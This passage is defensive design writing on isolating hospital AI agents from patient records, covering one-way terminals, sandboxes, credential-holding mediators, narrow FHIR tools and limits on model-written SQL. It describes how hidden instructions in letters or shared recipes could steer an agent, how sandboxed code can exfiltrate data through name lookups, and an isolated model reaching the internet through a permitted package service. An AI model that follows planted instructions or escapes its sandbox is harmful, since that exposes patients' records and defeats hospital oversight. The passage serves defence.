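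Those shared folders are more concerning because LLENS lets users save "recipes", written procedures that the agent follows later, and share them with a department. If an instruction from a letter ended up in a shared recipe, it could steer the agent when a colleague used that recipe for a different patient. The hospital could prevent this by having a person approve each recipe before it enters a shared folder and giving the sandbox read-only access to that folder.

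Keeping the model on site reduces its capability, though apparently not by much. Kimi K2.6, the model in LLENS, scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's 2026 medical licensing examination, against 493 for the best cloud models on a public leaderboard. Examination scores are an imperfect guide to clinical work, where the gap may be larger.

LLENS is not yet connected to the EHR. Users export data from the record and attach the file, so what the agent can read from the record depends on what each user chooses to export. The team plans to connect the agent to the EHR database "through Structured Query Language (SQL) or other means". If code in the sandbox can open that connection, the model will have direct access to the record, so a separate mediator should hold the database credential.

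### One-way designs

Firewalls are software, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one may be able to change its rules. A data diode avoids this problem by using hardware that can carry data in only one direction, such as a modified fibre-optic link. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) explains that if information can't leave a system, it stays confidential even after an attacker has compromised the system.

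Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, apply the idea to AI terminals for places such as clinics. The model runs on the terminal, which has no ordinary network connection. A hospital's central system encrypts the data for one patient's session, signs it and sends it through a hardware diode or a receive-only broadcast link. The patient's phone then sends the terminal the decryption key as an optical signal. The terminal shows its output on the screen as an optical code, which the phone scans.

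They compare three ways to enforce one-way traffic. A satellite or broadcast receiver has no transmitter, so no software can make it send. A certified hardware diode gives the same assurance on a cable. An ordinary network card with outgoing traffic disabled is weaker, because the card can still transmit and a faulty rule or a privileged program could turn outgoing traffic back on. They don't count a firewall rule alone as one-way.

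The central proof is that a worm or an intruder spreads by moving from one networked machine to another, so neither has a network path to a terminal without a network interface. This is convincing, though close to true by definition. The wider claim, that no remote attacker can compromise the terminal, also requires that the hardware is sound, that the terminal verifies the signature on everything it receives, and that nobody steals the signing key. Even then, a signature shows only who sent a file and that nobody has changed it since. If the hospital signs and sends a referral letter with a hidden instruction, the terminal will accept it.

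Some information still gets back to the operator. The phone that scans the screen is on a network, and it reports the terminal's identifier and when each session starts and ends. A tampered terminal could also hide patient data in the codes it displays, much as Lampson's untrusted service could hide data in a customer's bill. Srinivasan and Vasu have built a prototype with a satellite receiver and a small model of about two billion parameters, but they leave testing it in real use to later work. A provisional patent application covers parts of the design, and Srinivasan works for the company 6Hats AI Labs.

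The main difficulty for the metformin assistant is that a tool call is an outgoing message, which a one-way terminal can't send. The terminal can't request the latest eGFR from a mediator, so the central system has to select in advance what to send. If it sends an eGFR of 62 in the morning and the laboratory reports 38 at noon, the terminal will keep using 62 until the next transmission. The terminal can't file an order either, so a clinician would have to enter it in the EHR, which would have to apply the limits on eGFR and age.

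Updates and repairs become harder too. A satellite link at 50 megabits per second delivers a one-gigabyte model in about two and a half minutes and a 35-gigabyte model in about an hour and a half. A hardware diode can carry up to 10 gigabits per second. Over either link, the operator gets no acknowledgement that an update arrived and has to wait for a sign such as the start of the next session. A stolen terminal keeps its access until a signed cancellation reaches it. Technicians can send a restart command remotely, but they have to visit the terminal to read its diagnostic results.

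| | Bonn | LLENS | One-way terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | staff bring new models and packages in; the inner network can't download them | staff install packages in advance | operator sends them without acknowledgement |
| Writing to records | none in the pilot; possible through an added exception | none yet; users move files by hand | impossible over the inbound link; a person re-enters the order |
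| Remote support | a vendor outside needs a new opening | same | commands can go in, but diagnosis needs a visit |

The one-way terminal suits tasks where the hospital knows beforehand what the model needs and a person will act on the answer. An assistant that looks up current results and files orders needs traffic in both directions, which a diode would prevent, so it has to rely on zones and firewalls like Bonn's, with the mediator as one of the exceptions.

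### Sandboxes for code the model writes

The metformin assistant doesn't need to run code, so it is safest without a sandbox. A data analyst's assistant often needs one. Enda and colleagues tested their agent on 180 questions about hospital documents, some of which required it to filter or count entries across many files. On those, the agent answered 74.4% correctly with only search and reading tools, and 91.1% with only the sandbox. The agent's developers wrote the questions, but the result makes sense because a short program counts more reliably than a model reading page after page.

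Builders should treat model-written code as hostile even when the user is honest, because an injected instruction may have shaped it. They have to choose between running it in a container and in a virtual machine. Containers on one host share its kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and network access. A flaw in the kernel can let code escape its container and take over the host, including its firewall rules. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, so to reach the host, code must break through that kernel and then the software that simulates the hardware.

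Virtual machines use more memory than containers and usually start more slowly. A container may be enough for fixed, reviewed software such as a chat website, but a virtual machine is the better default for arbitrary code that handles patient data. LLENS uses nsjail, a lighter tool that isolates programs with features of the host's Linux kernel and so shares the weakness of containers. Whichever tool is used, the egress filter belongs outside the sandbox, on the host or on a separate firewall.

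The sandbox should hold no credentials. The application can place the necessary data in an input folder before the code starts and collect the results from an output folder afterwards, so the code never has to log in anywhere. Builders should search the sandbox's files, environment settings and saved command history for forgotten passwords. Many rented cloud machines also have a local address from which any program can request temporary credentials, so the firewall has to block that address.

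Separate jobs should share no writable storage. Otherwise, even without a network connection, code working on one patient's data can leave a copy for a job that another user starts later. A planted instruction can persist in the same way. The simplest arrangement is to create a fresh virtual machine for each job and delete it at the end. Users then lose the convenience of files that persist between conversations, as they do in LLENS. A hospital that wants to keep that feature can save selected files and load them only into later jobs by the same user on the same patient.

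Name lookups can carry data out of a sandbox, and they are easy to overlook. Before a program connects to a website, it sends the site's name to a lookup server (a DNS server) to get the numerical address. If that server doesn't have the address, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches a server that the owner of the name controls. A program could look up a name that contains a patient's eGFR, and the domain's owner would receive the number even if the firewall blocked every later connection. Removing the sandbox's gateway may not prevent this, because the host may forward the query for the sandbox. A sandbox that needs no network should have no lookup service. One that must reach a few machines can use a fixed list of their addresses.

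Package downloads are the other common gap. Programmers expect to install a missing package in seconds, so builders often leave a route open to a public package library or to an internal service that fetches from one. Installing packages in advance, as the LLENS team did, closes that route, but an analyst who needs an unusual package then has to wait for it.

### Every permitted destination belongs inside the boundary

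In July 2026, OpenAI's isolated models reached the internet through an internal package service they were allowed to access, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI has responded with more isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access.

Before allowing a connection through the firewall, a builder therefore has to account for everything the destination can reach. The builder can do this by listing every machine the sandbox may contact, then every machine those can contact, and so on until no new names appear. The builder should treat each machine on the list as if the model might control it. If the list includes the internet, or a path to the EHR that bypasses the mediator, the builder has to remove one of the connections.

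Under this rule, an internal package service has no internet connection of its own. Staff bring in checked packages, and the sandbox can read them but can't write to the service. The rule also applies to monitoring software that sends alerts by email, since an alert can contain text from the machine it monitors, and to Bonn's login directory. The airlock leads to fixed addresses, but a central directory usually connects to many other machines in a hospital, so the proxy should pass on only login requests.

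The mediator is a permitted destination too. In the metformin assistant's list of connections, the mediator can contact only the EHR's FHIR interface, at one address. If someone tampers with a package inside the mediator, this rule stops the package from sending patient data directly to the internet.

Not every machine can be sealed off, because an EHR has its own links to the outside world, which it may use to send prescriptions to pharmacies and messages to patients. A network rule can't distinguish a request for an eGFR from one to send a message when both go to the same address and port. That distinction has to come from the functions the mediator offers and the rights attached to its credential.

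### What US law requires

In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) sets national standards for protecting electronic health information. FindLaw reproduces the current rule's list of technical safeguards, which includes access control, audit controls and transmission security but not network segmentation, the division of a network into zones.

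The access-control standard still matters for an agent. Under eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, a system that holds electronic health information may admit only "persons or software programs that have been granted access rights". A mediator is a software program, so a hospital has to decide which rights it gets. The hospital can enforce that decision with zones and firewalls or by other means. Srinivasan and Vasu argue that a terminal without a network connection meets the rule's transmission requirement by design. Even if they are right, the terminal still needs access control because it handles patient data during a session.

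*HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), a revision proposed by the US Department of Health and Human Services, would explicitly require hospitals to segment their systems with technical controls. It gives the example of a payment terminal on the same network as an EHR. If nothing separates the two, an intruder who takes over the terminal can move across to the patient records. The segmentation would have to be done "in a reasonable and appropriate manner". What counts as reasonable would depend on each hospital's risk analysis, so the proposal doesn't prescribe Bonn's three zones or any other layout. Hospitals would also have to test their access controls at least once a year.

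HHS's proposed revision would also make nearly all of the rule's safeguards mandatory. Some, including encryption, are currently "addressable", which means a hospital for which they aren't reasonable and appropriate can comply without them if it meets certain conditions.

By early December 2026, the proposal was still pending. HHS had moved it to its long-term agenda and expected final action in July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates are non-binding planning estimates. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suspect that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones that it thinks reduce risk most. National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* explains that the HIPAA rule HHS finalised in November 2026 changes the separate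 Privacy Rule and leaves the Security Rule as it was, although it has sometimes been described as a security update.

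## Supplying patient data through fixed tools

Once the mediator is the only route to the record, its functions determine how much the model can read. In the narrowest design, software picks out a few values before the conversation starts, and the model can't request more. In the widest, the mediator runs any SQL database query the model writes. A wider design lets the model answer more questions, but a mistake or an injected instruction can reach more records.

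### Loading data before the session

MedChat (Ruhland, Bahcivan and colleagues, 2026) is a virtual doctor that interviews patients on a screen before they see a real one. It is designed to run offline on a clinic's own computer. Staff register the patient, and software extracts the relevant parts of the patient's history and gives them to the model before the interview. The model has no tools, so it can't fetch anything else. After the interview it writes a structured summary, which separate code stores in a database. The model has no database credential. Current models can query databases through tool calls, but Ruhland and colleagues left this feature out for security.

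In this design, the model has no tools that an injected instruction could make it call. A patient who tells MedChat to list everyone with HIV may spoil her own summary, but the model cannot open another record. The clinic can also keep an exact copy of what the model received from the patient's history.

The published measurements barely cover the data supply. MedChat took an average of 2.9 seconds to start replying over 100 simulated sessions, and spent most of that time drawing its animated face. A medical professional reviewed 100 responses and found them coherent and suitable for taking a history. The one consultation the paper describes involved a simulated patient with no stored history, so there was nothing to preload. A clinical evaluation in Bochum is still in preparation.

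For the metformin assistant, the preloaded text could be a single line with an eGFR of 62 and its date, which would answer the usual question. As with the one-way terminal, though, the model would miss a lower result that arrived during the conversation. The mediator would read the eGFR again and stop the order, but the clinician might already have told the patient that she could start the drug.

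With preloading, somebody also has to guess in advance what the model will need. Loading the whole chart is an easy way to avoid missing something, but it also gives the model psychiatric notes and any letter with a hidden instruction, so preloading restricts what the model sees only if the list of values is short.

### Returning totals instead of patients

A model may not need to see any individual's data when its task concerns a group of patients. AgentScore, the system described in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026), uses a model to write bedside checklists that predict outcomes such as death in hospital.

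The model sees a description of the dataset, the names and meanings of its variables, and statistics about the patients as a group. It proposes a rule, such as "lung function is at most half the predicted value". Ordinary code applies the rule to the patients' records and returns a measure of how well it separates those who had the outcome from those who didn't. Weak and repetitive rules are dropped. The model then assembles a checklist of up to six rules and revises the checklist after receiving a score for it. Only the code reads the records, so the model doesn't need access to them.

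The measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome scores higher than one who didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect checklist gives 1. AgentScore averaged 0.71 over eight tasks, close to the 0.72 of logistic regression and the 0.73 of decision trees, two standard methods fitted directly to the records. Without the tools and their feedback, the model's checklists averaged only 0.59. For this kind of task, totals gave the model most of the information it needed.

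The model ran on Microsoft's cloud, so the totals left the researchers' own machines. A test found almost no leaks about individuals, but Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues warn that this does not formally guarantee privacy, because totals can sometimes reveal a person.

This design can't support the metformin assistant, since the ward's average eGFR doesn't show whether a particular patient can take the drug. It would suit a manager who wants to know how many metformin patients are overdue for their yearly test.

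### One patient at a time

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 750 cases that require searching a patient's record. The records are real but de-identified, and come from one large American medical centre. In a typical case, the agent must determine whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes or no, or report that the record lacks the necessary data or is medically ambiguous.

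The agents' main tools are organized by clinical category, such as laboratory results, medications, notes and imaging. Each call returns part of one patient's chart. A separate tool server holds the credential for the data, and the agents can reach the data only through that server. The server logs every call so that researchers can replay it.

The sixteen systems in the test answered between 65.3% and 76.1% of cases correctly. Chatrath and colleagues also used the logs to check how each system reached its answers. When they stopped counting correct answers that relied on a forbidden shortcut, such as treating an order for a scan as proof that the scan took place, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points.

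The agents consulted 69% to 90% of the record sources that a case required, so some of the missing evidence was available but they never requested it. The benchmark did not include agents that read the raw database, so it doesn't show whether fixed tools helped or hurt accuracy.

"One patient at a time" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. The question includes the patient's identifier, the tools include a patient search, and the scoring checks whether the agent queried the correct patient, so the model apparently chooses the identifier in each call and could enter another patient's. That is acceptable in a benchmark with de-identified data, but in a hospital it would let the model open the wrong chart by mistake.

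### Read-only queries inside the hospital network

In *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records*, Bellucci, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected models to the records of more than six million patients at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Their system, MedCP, answers research questions such as what proportion of patients newly taking a loop diuretic develop low potassium within 30 days.

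No programmer could write a function for every such question, so MedCP lets the model write the SQL. MedCP has only four tools. Two describe the available data and two run queries, one on patient records and the other on a database of links between diseases, genes and drugs.

UCSF also limits the risk by removing identifying details before the records enter this database. MedCP runs on the researcher's machine inside the hospital network, and prompts and results reach the models through an endpoint on the same network. The model's instructions, a check on each query, and a database account that can't write all enforce read-only access. The model sees the query results, which can be counts or rows about individual de-identified patients. The database credentials stay in MedCP's local configuration, and the system logs its queries for review.

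When an analysis is too complicated for SQL, the model writes and runs Python code. If that code runs on the same machine with the researcher's permissions, the code could find and use the stored password. At UCSF, the account could only read de-identified data. A hospital that copied the arrangement for its live records would give the model direct access to them.

Two experts graded the answers to 100 research questions from 0 (wrong or misleading) to 2 (fully correct). With patient records alone, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.05 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.84. Access to the second database raised these scores to 1.27 and 1.02. Common errors included wrong time windows and denominators, which still produce a plausible number, so a researcher has to read the query to notice them. A programmer can make the same mistakes in a fixed function, but colleagues can test that function once, before any clinician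 relies on it.

Bellucci and colleagues measured answer quality but didn't test whether an attacker could get past the three layers. The only design that gives the model wider access lets it run free-form SQL on live, identifiable records.

### ChatEHR, a system in clinical use

Stanford Health Care launched ChatEHR in the summer of 2025. Medical staff open it inside the EHR and ask questions about the patient whose chart they are viewing. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes the path of a question:

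1. The chat window takes the clinician's credentials and the current patient from the EHR through an integration service.
2. It sends the question to a function server.
3. The function server calls a data service, which reads the record through FHIR and rearranges it into a form that suits a language model.
4. The function server also calls a router, which selects a model. All model traffic passes through a gateway that Stanford hosts itself, where software checks authorisation and logs the calls.
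5. Several model calls can run at once, with one handling medications and another laboratory results, before the answer returns to the chat window.

The function server fetches the data, so ChatEHR seems closer to a system that preloads data than to an agent that chooses its own tool calls. Clinicians can limit the dates and types of data before they start.

The first version read from a reporting database that updated only overnight, which was too slow for clinical decisions. The team then tried adding live messages from other hospital systems, but found the combination hard to maintain and moved to FHIR.

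The current data service keeps copies of frequently used data to save time. A hospital that does this should check the user's access rights even when it serves a stored copy, and should never use a stored copy to decide on a drug order.

Stanford HAI gives no figures for accuracy or use, and it doesn't say whether the FHIR requests run with the clinician's own rights or those of a single service account.

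### Whose rights a request carries

If each request carries the user's access rights, the EHR can reject one that the mediator allowed by mistake. With a service account that can read every chart, the mediator's own code is the only thing stopping a user from reading the whole hospital's records.

Norm Hardy named the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a shared compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also choose a file to receive its debugging output. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

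The compiler had two sets of rights, its own and the user's, and couldn't specify which set applied to which file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which combines the name of a thing with the right to use it. A user who has no right to the billing file then has no capability for it to pass to the compiler.

A hospital mediator can fail in the same way. Suppose a nurse asks the assistant about a neighbour who is a patient on another ward. The EHR would refuse the nurse, but it accepts the request because it comes from the mediator's service account. To prevent this, the mediator would need its own copy of the hospital's access rules, updated whenever staff change roles.

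Ready-made servers often don't help. Errico and colleagues report that tools offered through the Model Context Protocol often have more authority than they need. The protocol added support for OAuth, a common standard for delegating access, only in March 2025, and using OAuth is optional. Knostic, a security company, found more than 1,800 of these servers on the public internet with no authentication. A bug in the server of Asana, a project-management software company, exposed customers' data to other customers. Errico and colleagues recommend that each user log in separately and that each request carry limited rights.

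Health software has a standard for this called SMART on FHIR, which builds on OAuth. When a clinician opens the assistant from a patient's chart, the EHR passes a launch code to the mediator. The mediator returns the code with a list of the rights it wants, called scopes. If the EHR approves them, it issues an access token, a temporary credential, and identifies the patient whose chart is open. The metformin mediator could request these scopes:

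```
launch                        take the patient from the open chart
patient/Observation.rs        read and search this patient's observations
patient/MedicationRequest.c   create medication orders for this patient
```

The word before the slash sets whose data the token covers. A token with `patient/` covers one patient, one with `user/` would cover every patient the clinician may see, and `system/` is for programs that run without a user. The letters at the end stand for create, read, update, delete and search.

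If a bug in the mediator now sends the identifier of the nurse's neighbour, the EHR should reject the request, because the token covers a different patient. A scope also doesn't add to the user's rights, so a nurse who can't prescribe shouldn't be able to do so just because the assistant's token includes `patient/MedicationRequest.c`.

Scopes are still too coarse to replace fixed functions. `patient/Observation.rs` gives access to the eGFR, but also to every other laboratory result, vital signs and often smoking history. Newer versions of the standard can restrict a scope to laboratory results, though support varies between EHRs. No scope can express the rule that an order needs an eGFR of at least 45.

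The mediator should hold the token and keep it out of the model's text and process. A failed connection can produce an error message that includes an address, an account name or even a password, so the mediator should log the full message privately and return a short fixed code to the model.

### An eGFR tool with no patient argument

If the eGFR function lets the model supply the patient identifier, the model could supply the wrong one, either by mistake or because of an injected instruction. Checking the clinician's access rights wouldn't always catch this, because she may be entitled to see both patients' records.

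A safer function has no patient argument. When the clinician opens the assistant, the mediator stores her identity, the patient's identifier and the access token under a random session code. The application attaches this code to each tool call separately from the text that the model writes. The model receives only this description:

```
{ "name": "get_latest_egfr",
  "description": "Latest eGFR for the patient whose chart is open",
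  "inputSchema": { "type": "object",
                   "properties": {},
                   "additionalProperties": false } }
```

The last line of the schema means that the function accepts no arguments. The model's request is therefore always the same:

```
{ "name": "get_latest_egfr", "arguments": {} }
```

The mediator looks up the session, adds the patient's identifier and sends a FHIR search for her latest eGFR. It returns four fields:

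```
{ "egfr": 62, "unit": "mL/min/1.73m2",
  "collected": "2026-11-23", "age_days": 12 }
```

Writing even this small function takes some clinical knowledge. Laboratories can file eGFR under different codes depending on the formula, and a search that omits one of them may return an old result as the latest. The mediator should also skip results that the laboratory has marked as errors. Some laboratories report a healthy value only as "above 60", so the reply format needs a way to represent that without allowing free text.

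Now suppose a hidden instruction tells the model to fetch the eGFR of patient 7654321. The closest it can come is this:

```
{ "name": "get_latest_egfr", "arguments": { "patient_id": "7654321" } }
```

The mediator refuses the call because the function accepts no arguments. If it ignored the extra field instead, it would return the current patient's 62, and the model might report that value as the other patient's.

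The ordering function gets the patient's identity from the same session, so the model can't mix up two patients on the ward. An order can still be wrong if the clinician has the wrong chart open or the laboratory has filed a result under the wrong name. The assistant's window should therefore show the patient's name, taken directly from the EHR.

When the clinician moves to another chart, the mediator has to end the session and the application has to start an empty conversation. Otherwise the first patient's eGFR stays in the conversation, and the model could use it to answer a question about the second patient.

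The table compares the designs for the metformin task.

| Data supply | What the model could see | Could it request another patient's eGFR? | Could it see a result that arrives mid-session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preloaded values | one eGFR and its date | no | no |
| Totals only | statistics for a group | no | only as a change in the totals |
| Patient tools, model names the patient | latest eGFR of any patient it names | yes, if the user's rights allow it | yes |
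| Patient tools, mediator fixes the patient | latest eGFR of the open chart | no | yes |
| Free SQL | anything the database account can read | yes | yes, on a live database |

For this assistant, the fourth row is the best choice. It is almost as narrow as preloading, and it can return a new result.

### Questions nobody foresaw

A clinician who sees an eGFR of 62 may want to know whether it was 90 a year ago, because a rapid fall could change her decision. `get_latest_egfr` can't provide the earlier value. Agents can handle questions about such changes when they have the data. In CliniCARE-Bench, the sixteen systems correctly answered an average of 89.2% of the cases about whether a patient's kidney function was getting worse across several admissions.

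The hospital could add a function that returns every eGFR from the past two years and still takes no patient argument. The next clinician might ask about the patient's weight, or why another doctor stopped metformin in 2024. The reason for stopping metformin is probably in a note, and a function that returns notes would also return any instruction hidden in them. Because the patient is fixed, the model can read only her data, but each new function lets it read more of her record.

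Chatrath and colleagues give agents a capped, read-only SQL tool for data they can't find with the fixed clinical tools. The benchmark logs these queries separately, so researchers can count them to measure what the clinical tools lack. The paper doesn't report the count. Researchers would also have to read the queries, because an agent may use SQL even when a suitable clinical tool exists.

A SQL fallback is a reasonable way to find gaps in the fixed tools when the data is de-identified, but on live records it would reopen the access that the tools were meant to close. A hospital could instead offer a function that logs what the model couldn't find and returns no data. Staff could read the log each month and decide which functions to add. In the meantime, the clinician can look up the answer in the chart, as she would without the assistant.

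### The minimum necessary standard

American hospitals also have a legal reason to keep functions narrow. HIPAA's Privacy Rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to limit the use and disclosure of health information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. For internal uses, a hospital has to identify which staff need access and to which categories of information. Where the standard applies, the hospital needs a specific justification to use an entire medical record.

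The standard doesn't apply when a hospital discloses information to another healthcare provider who is treating the patient, or when that provider requests it. This exception doesn't mention uses within the hospital. It probably doesn't cover sending a chart to an outside company that runs the model, since that company isn't a healthcare provider.

The standard doesn't prescribe any of these designs, but some are easier to justify under it. A list of fixed functions already specifies which information the assistant can obtain and for which task. Preloading a whole chart to answer a question about one eGFR would be hard to defend, even if the answer mentioned nothing else, because the standard covers use as well as disclosure. The issue largely doesn't arise with MedCP because it uses de-identified data, which falls outside the Privacy Rule if properly de-identified.

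These exceptions may have changed. In 2021, HHS proposed exempting some care coordination from the standard, and in November 2026 it finalised changes to the Privacy Rule. A hospital should check the current text before deciding what its assistant may read.

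## Limiting the queries when the model writes SQL

Programs use SQL (Structured Query Language) to get data from most databases. They can also use it to change or delete the data and to control who may see it.

Teams let models write SQL because a fixed function answers only the questions its programmer foresaw, and many people with good questions can't write a query. *M3* (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know which three drugs doctors most often prescribed to patients aged 60 or over after a diagnosis of anaemia. The SQL for that question takes about thirty lines.

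Free SQL makes the mediator's job harder. When the model calls `get_latest_egfr`, the mediator already knows what will happen. When the model sends a query, something has to work out from the text what it would do, or else restrict what any query can do. A builder can put the limit in five places:

| Place | How it works |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The model's instructions list the tables and columns it may use |
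| Text filter | The mediator searches the query for forbidden words or patterns |
| Parser | The mediator breaks the query into its grammatical parts and checks them |
| Read-only transaction | The mediator tells the database to refuse changes, then passes on the query |
| Account rights | An administrator decides which tables, columns and rows the mediator's database account can use |

### Rules in the prompt

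*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) measures how well models follow such instructions. It uses two standard sets of database questions and gives each column a rule. Some columns are open, some are hidden, and some can appear only in a condition. Others can appear only inside a count, sum or average, so a query can return the average salary but not one person's.

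Claude Opus 4.5 broke the rules on 20.4% of the questions in one set and 17.8% in the other, even though nobody tried to trick the models. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the obvious query for many of these questions was a forbidden one. But it would have to be far lower before a hospital could rely on the model to follow the rules.

Asking models to check their own queries helped, but three open models still broke the rules on 1.4% to 27% of the questions in the first set. Miyamoto and colleagues note that a model checking its query tends to miss the same violations it missed when writing it. The check also made the models refuse more often, and for one of them the share of questions that got a permitted, working query fell from 50% to 28%.

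Their own remedy removes forbidden columns from the model's options whenever the grammar calls for a column name, so the model can't write a forbidden query. Violations fell to zero for all three open models. The method needs access to the model's word-by-word probabilities, so the researchers couldn't use it on the commercial models they tested, and it covers only basic SQL. A permitted query can still be wrong. On questions the rules allowed, the largest of the three models returned the right result 48% of the time in one set and 18% in the other.

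*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with job roles, such as a sales analyst who may read sales but not staff records. The benchmark contains 21,502 question-and-role pairs across 53 databases. Even GPT-5 sometimes wrote queries that its role didn't permit, and one small model built for SQL did so in 65% of cases on one of the three question sets. Some models reasoned correctly about the rules but still wrote a forbidden query.

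Both teams' results are a reason to enforce the rules outside the prompt, but the prompt should still include them. If the database refuses a query, the data is safe but the user has no answer. A model given the rules can often write a permitted query instead, or explain at once why it can't help. Fei and colleagues therefore want the database to enforce the rules and the model to be told what the database will accept.

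### Filters and parsers

A text filter is the easiest check to write. It might reject any query that contains the word "delete", or accept only queries that begin with SELECT, the SQL command for reading. Such filters block some harmless queries, such as one that uses a column called `delete_date`. They also let some harmful ones through, because a filter and a database can interpret the same text differently.

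Several recent failures are of this kind. According to the security company Akamai, the server that gives models access to the Apache Doris database checked only the first part of each query. *CVE-2026-48774*, an entry in OSV's public catalogue of software flaws, describes a similar gap in ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and databases. Its query tool for models was supposed to be read-only, but a caller could use it to change data.

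In September 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reported flaws in the read-only checks of two of its free Model Context Protocol servers for databases. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a bulletin of 4 September, concerns the server for PostgreSQL, a widely used free database. That server compared each query with an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, so a crafted query could change data. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what is permitted and refuse the rest applies here.

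AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), published five days later, describes a worse failure of the same component. In the server's default read-only mode, a crafted statement could run operating-system commands on the machine that hosted the database. An attacker could exploit either flaw without a login by placing SQL in content that the server would process while a legitimate user was working, the same route a prompt injection takes. Version 1.1.7 of the server fixes both flaws.

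The second flaw affected only databases that customers ran themselves, and only if the server's account was a superuser (an account with unrestricted rights) or had the right to run programs on the host. Without those rights, the query would still have passed the faulty check, but PostgreSQL would have refused to run the program.

The check in AWS's server for MySQL, another common database, mishandled comments, the notes programmers leave inside a query. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) calls the server's read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says that the database user's permissions are the effective boundary.

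A parser is a better check because it turns the query into a tree that shows each command, table, column and function, so a column called `delete_date` is not mistaken for a DELETE command. The mediator can then accept only a single SELECT on tables it recognises. It can also rewrite the query. Frees (2025), in *Extending ResourceLink*, describes servers that add a condition to each query so that it returns only one customer's rows. He warns that this takes sophisticated code, because databases use different dialects and queries can be nested.

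Parser-based checks can fail for the same reason as text filters, though less often. Postgres MCP Pro, a server with a restricted mode, parsed each query and compared its functions with a list of permitted ones. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) reports that version 0.3.0 skipped this comparison for functions in one part of a query, because the parser placed them under a different type of node in the tree, which the check did not inspect. This let a caller read files on the database's host. By default, PostgreSQL lets only superusers call the functions that read such files, so here too an account with few privileges would have prevented the file reads.

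### Read-only transactions

A transaction is a group of statements that a database handles as one unit. In PostgreSQL, a program can open a transaction as read-only, and the database then rejects changes to its tables until the transaction ends. This looks much safer than a filter because the database itself enforces the restriction.

For each tool call, Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL took a connection to the database, opened a read-only transaction, ran the model's query and then cancelled the transaction. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how a query could escape the read-only limit. The server treated the model's text as one query, but the database accepted several statements in one text, including a statement that ended the transaction. Any statements after that ran without the read-only limit, and the server's attempt to cancel the transaction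 had no effect because it had already ended.

The flaw was in the first release, on 19 November 2024, and a researcher reported it eight days later. Anthropic fixed the code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but the package that people download never included the fix. In August 2025 it still had about 21,000 downloads a week. A hospital that installs a server like this has to check whether anyone still maintains it.

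The fix is for the mediator to send each query as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to a single statement, and to discard the connection after every call. Discarding it matters because programs usually reuse connections, and a query can change a connection's settings. Datadog Security Labs showed that one caller could set the query time limit to one millisecond, making other people's queries on that connection fail. Restricting the account's permissions doesn't prevent this, because PostgreSQL lets any account change that setting for its own session.

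Even when it works, a read-only transaction does nothing for confidentiality. The model can still read every table that the account can read.

### The rights of the database account

When an account sends a query, PostgreSQL parses it, works out which tables and columns it touches, and compares them with the account's rights. The same program checks the query and runs it, so the query can't be interpreted one way for the check and another way when it runs. This is the main reason account rights hold when the other limits fail. These rights also apply however the query arrives, whether through the mediator's SQL tool, a bug in another tool or a stolen password.

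In both bulletins on its PostgreSQL server, AWS calls a dedicated account (a *role*, in PostgreSQL) with minimal privileges "the strongest control". It advises against connecting as a superuser or as the main administrator of a database cluster. For read-only use, the role should have only the rights to connect, use the necessary schemas (named groups of tables) and read from them. If the agent has to write, the administrator should grant permission for each kind of change separately, on particular tables. AWS keeps the filter as a second layer. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems in which models write SQL, also recommends read-only roles for agents.

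AWS also suggests configuring the role so that every transaction is read-only. This is worth doing, but in PostgreSQL the setting is only a default that a query can change, so protecting the data depends on not giving the role write permission.

An administrator can make the rights much finer than "may read this table":

- A column grant covers only the columns it names. In PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, a user called Alice may read every column of a table except the one for password data. If she asks for the whole table, the database returns an error.
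- A view is a stored query that behaves like a table. An account with rights to the view alone can't read the rest of the table underneath. A view can also contain only averages, which enforces the salary rule that models broke so often.
- Row-level security attaches a condition to a table, and PostgreSQL tests each row against it before applying almost any condition from the query itself. If an administrator turns it on and writes no rule, ordinary accounts see no rows at all.

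Superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute always bypass row-level security, and a table's owner normally does too. A developer who tests the rules while logged in as the owner will see every row and may conclude that the rules are broken. Letting the mediator connect as the owner is more dangerous, because the rules then don't limit which rows it can access.

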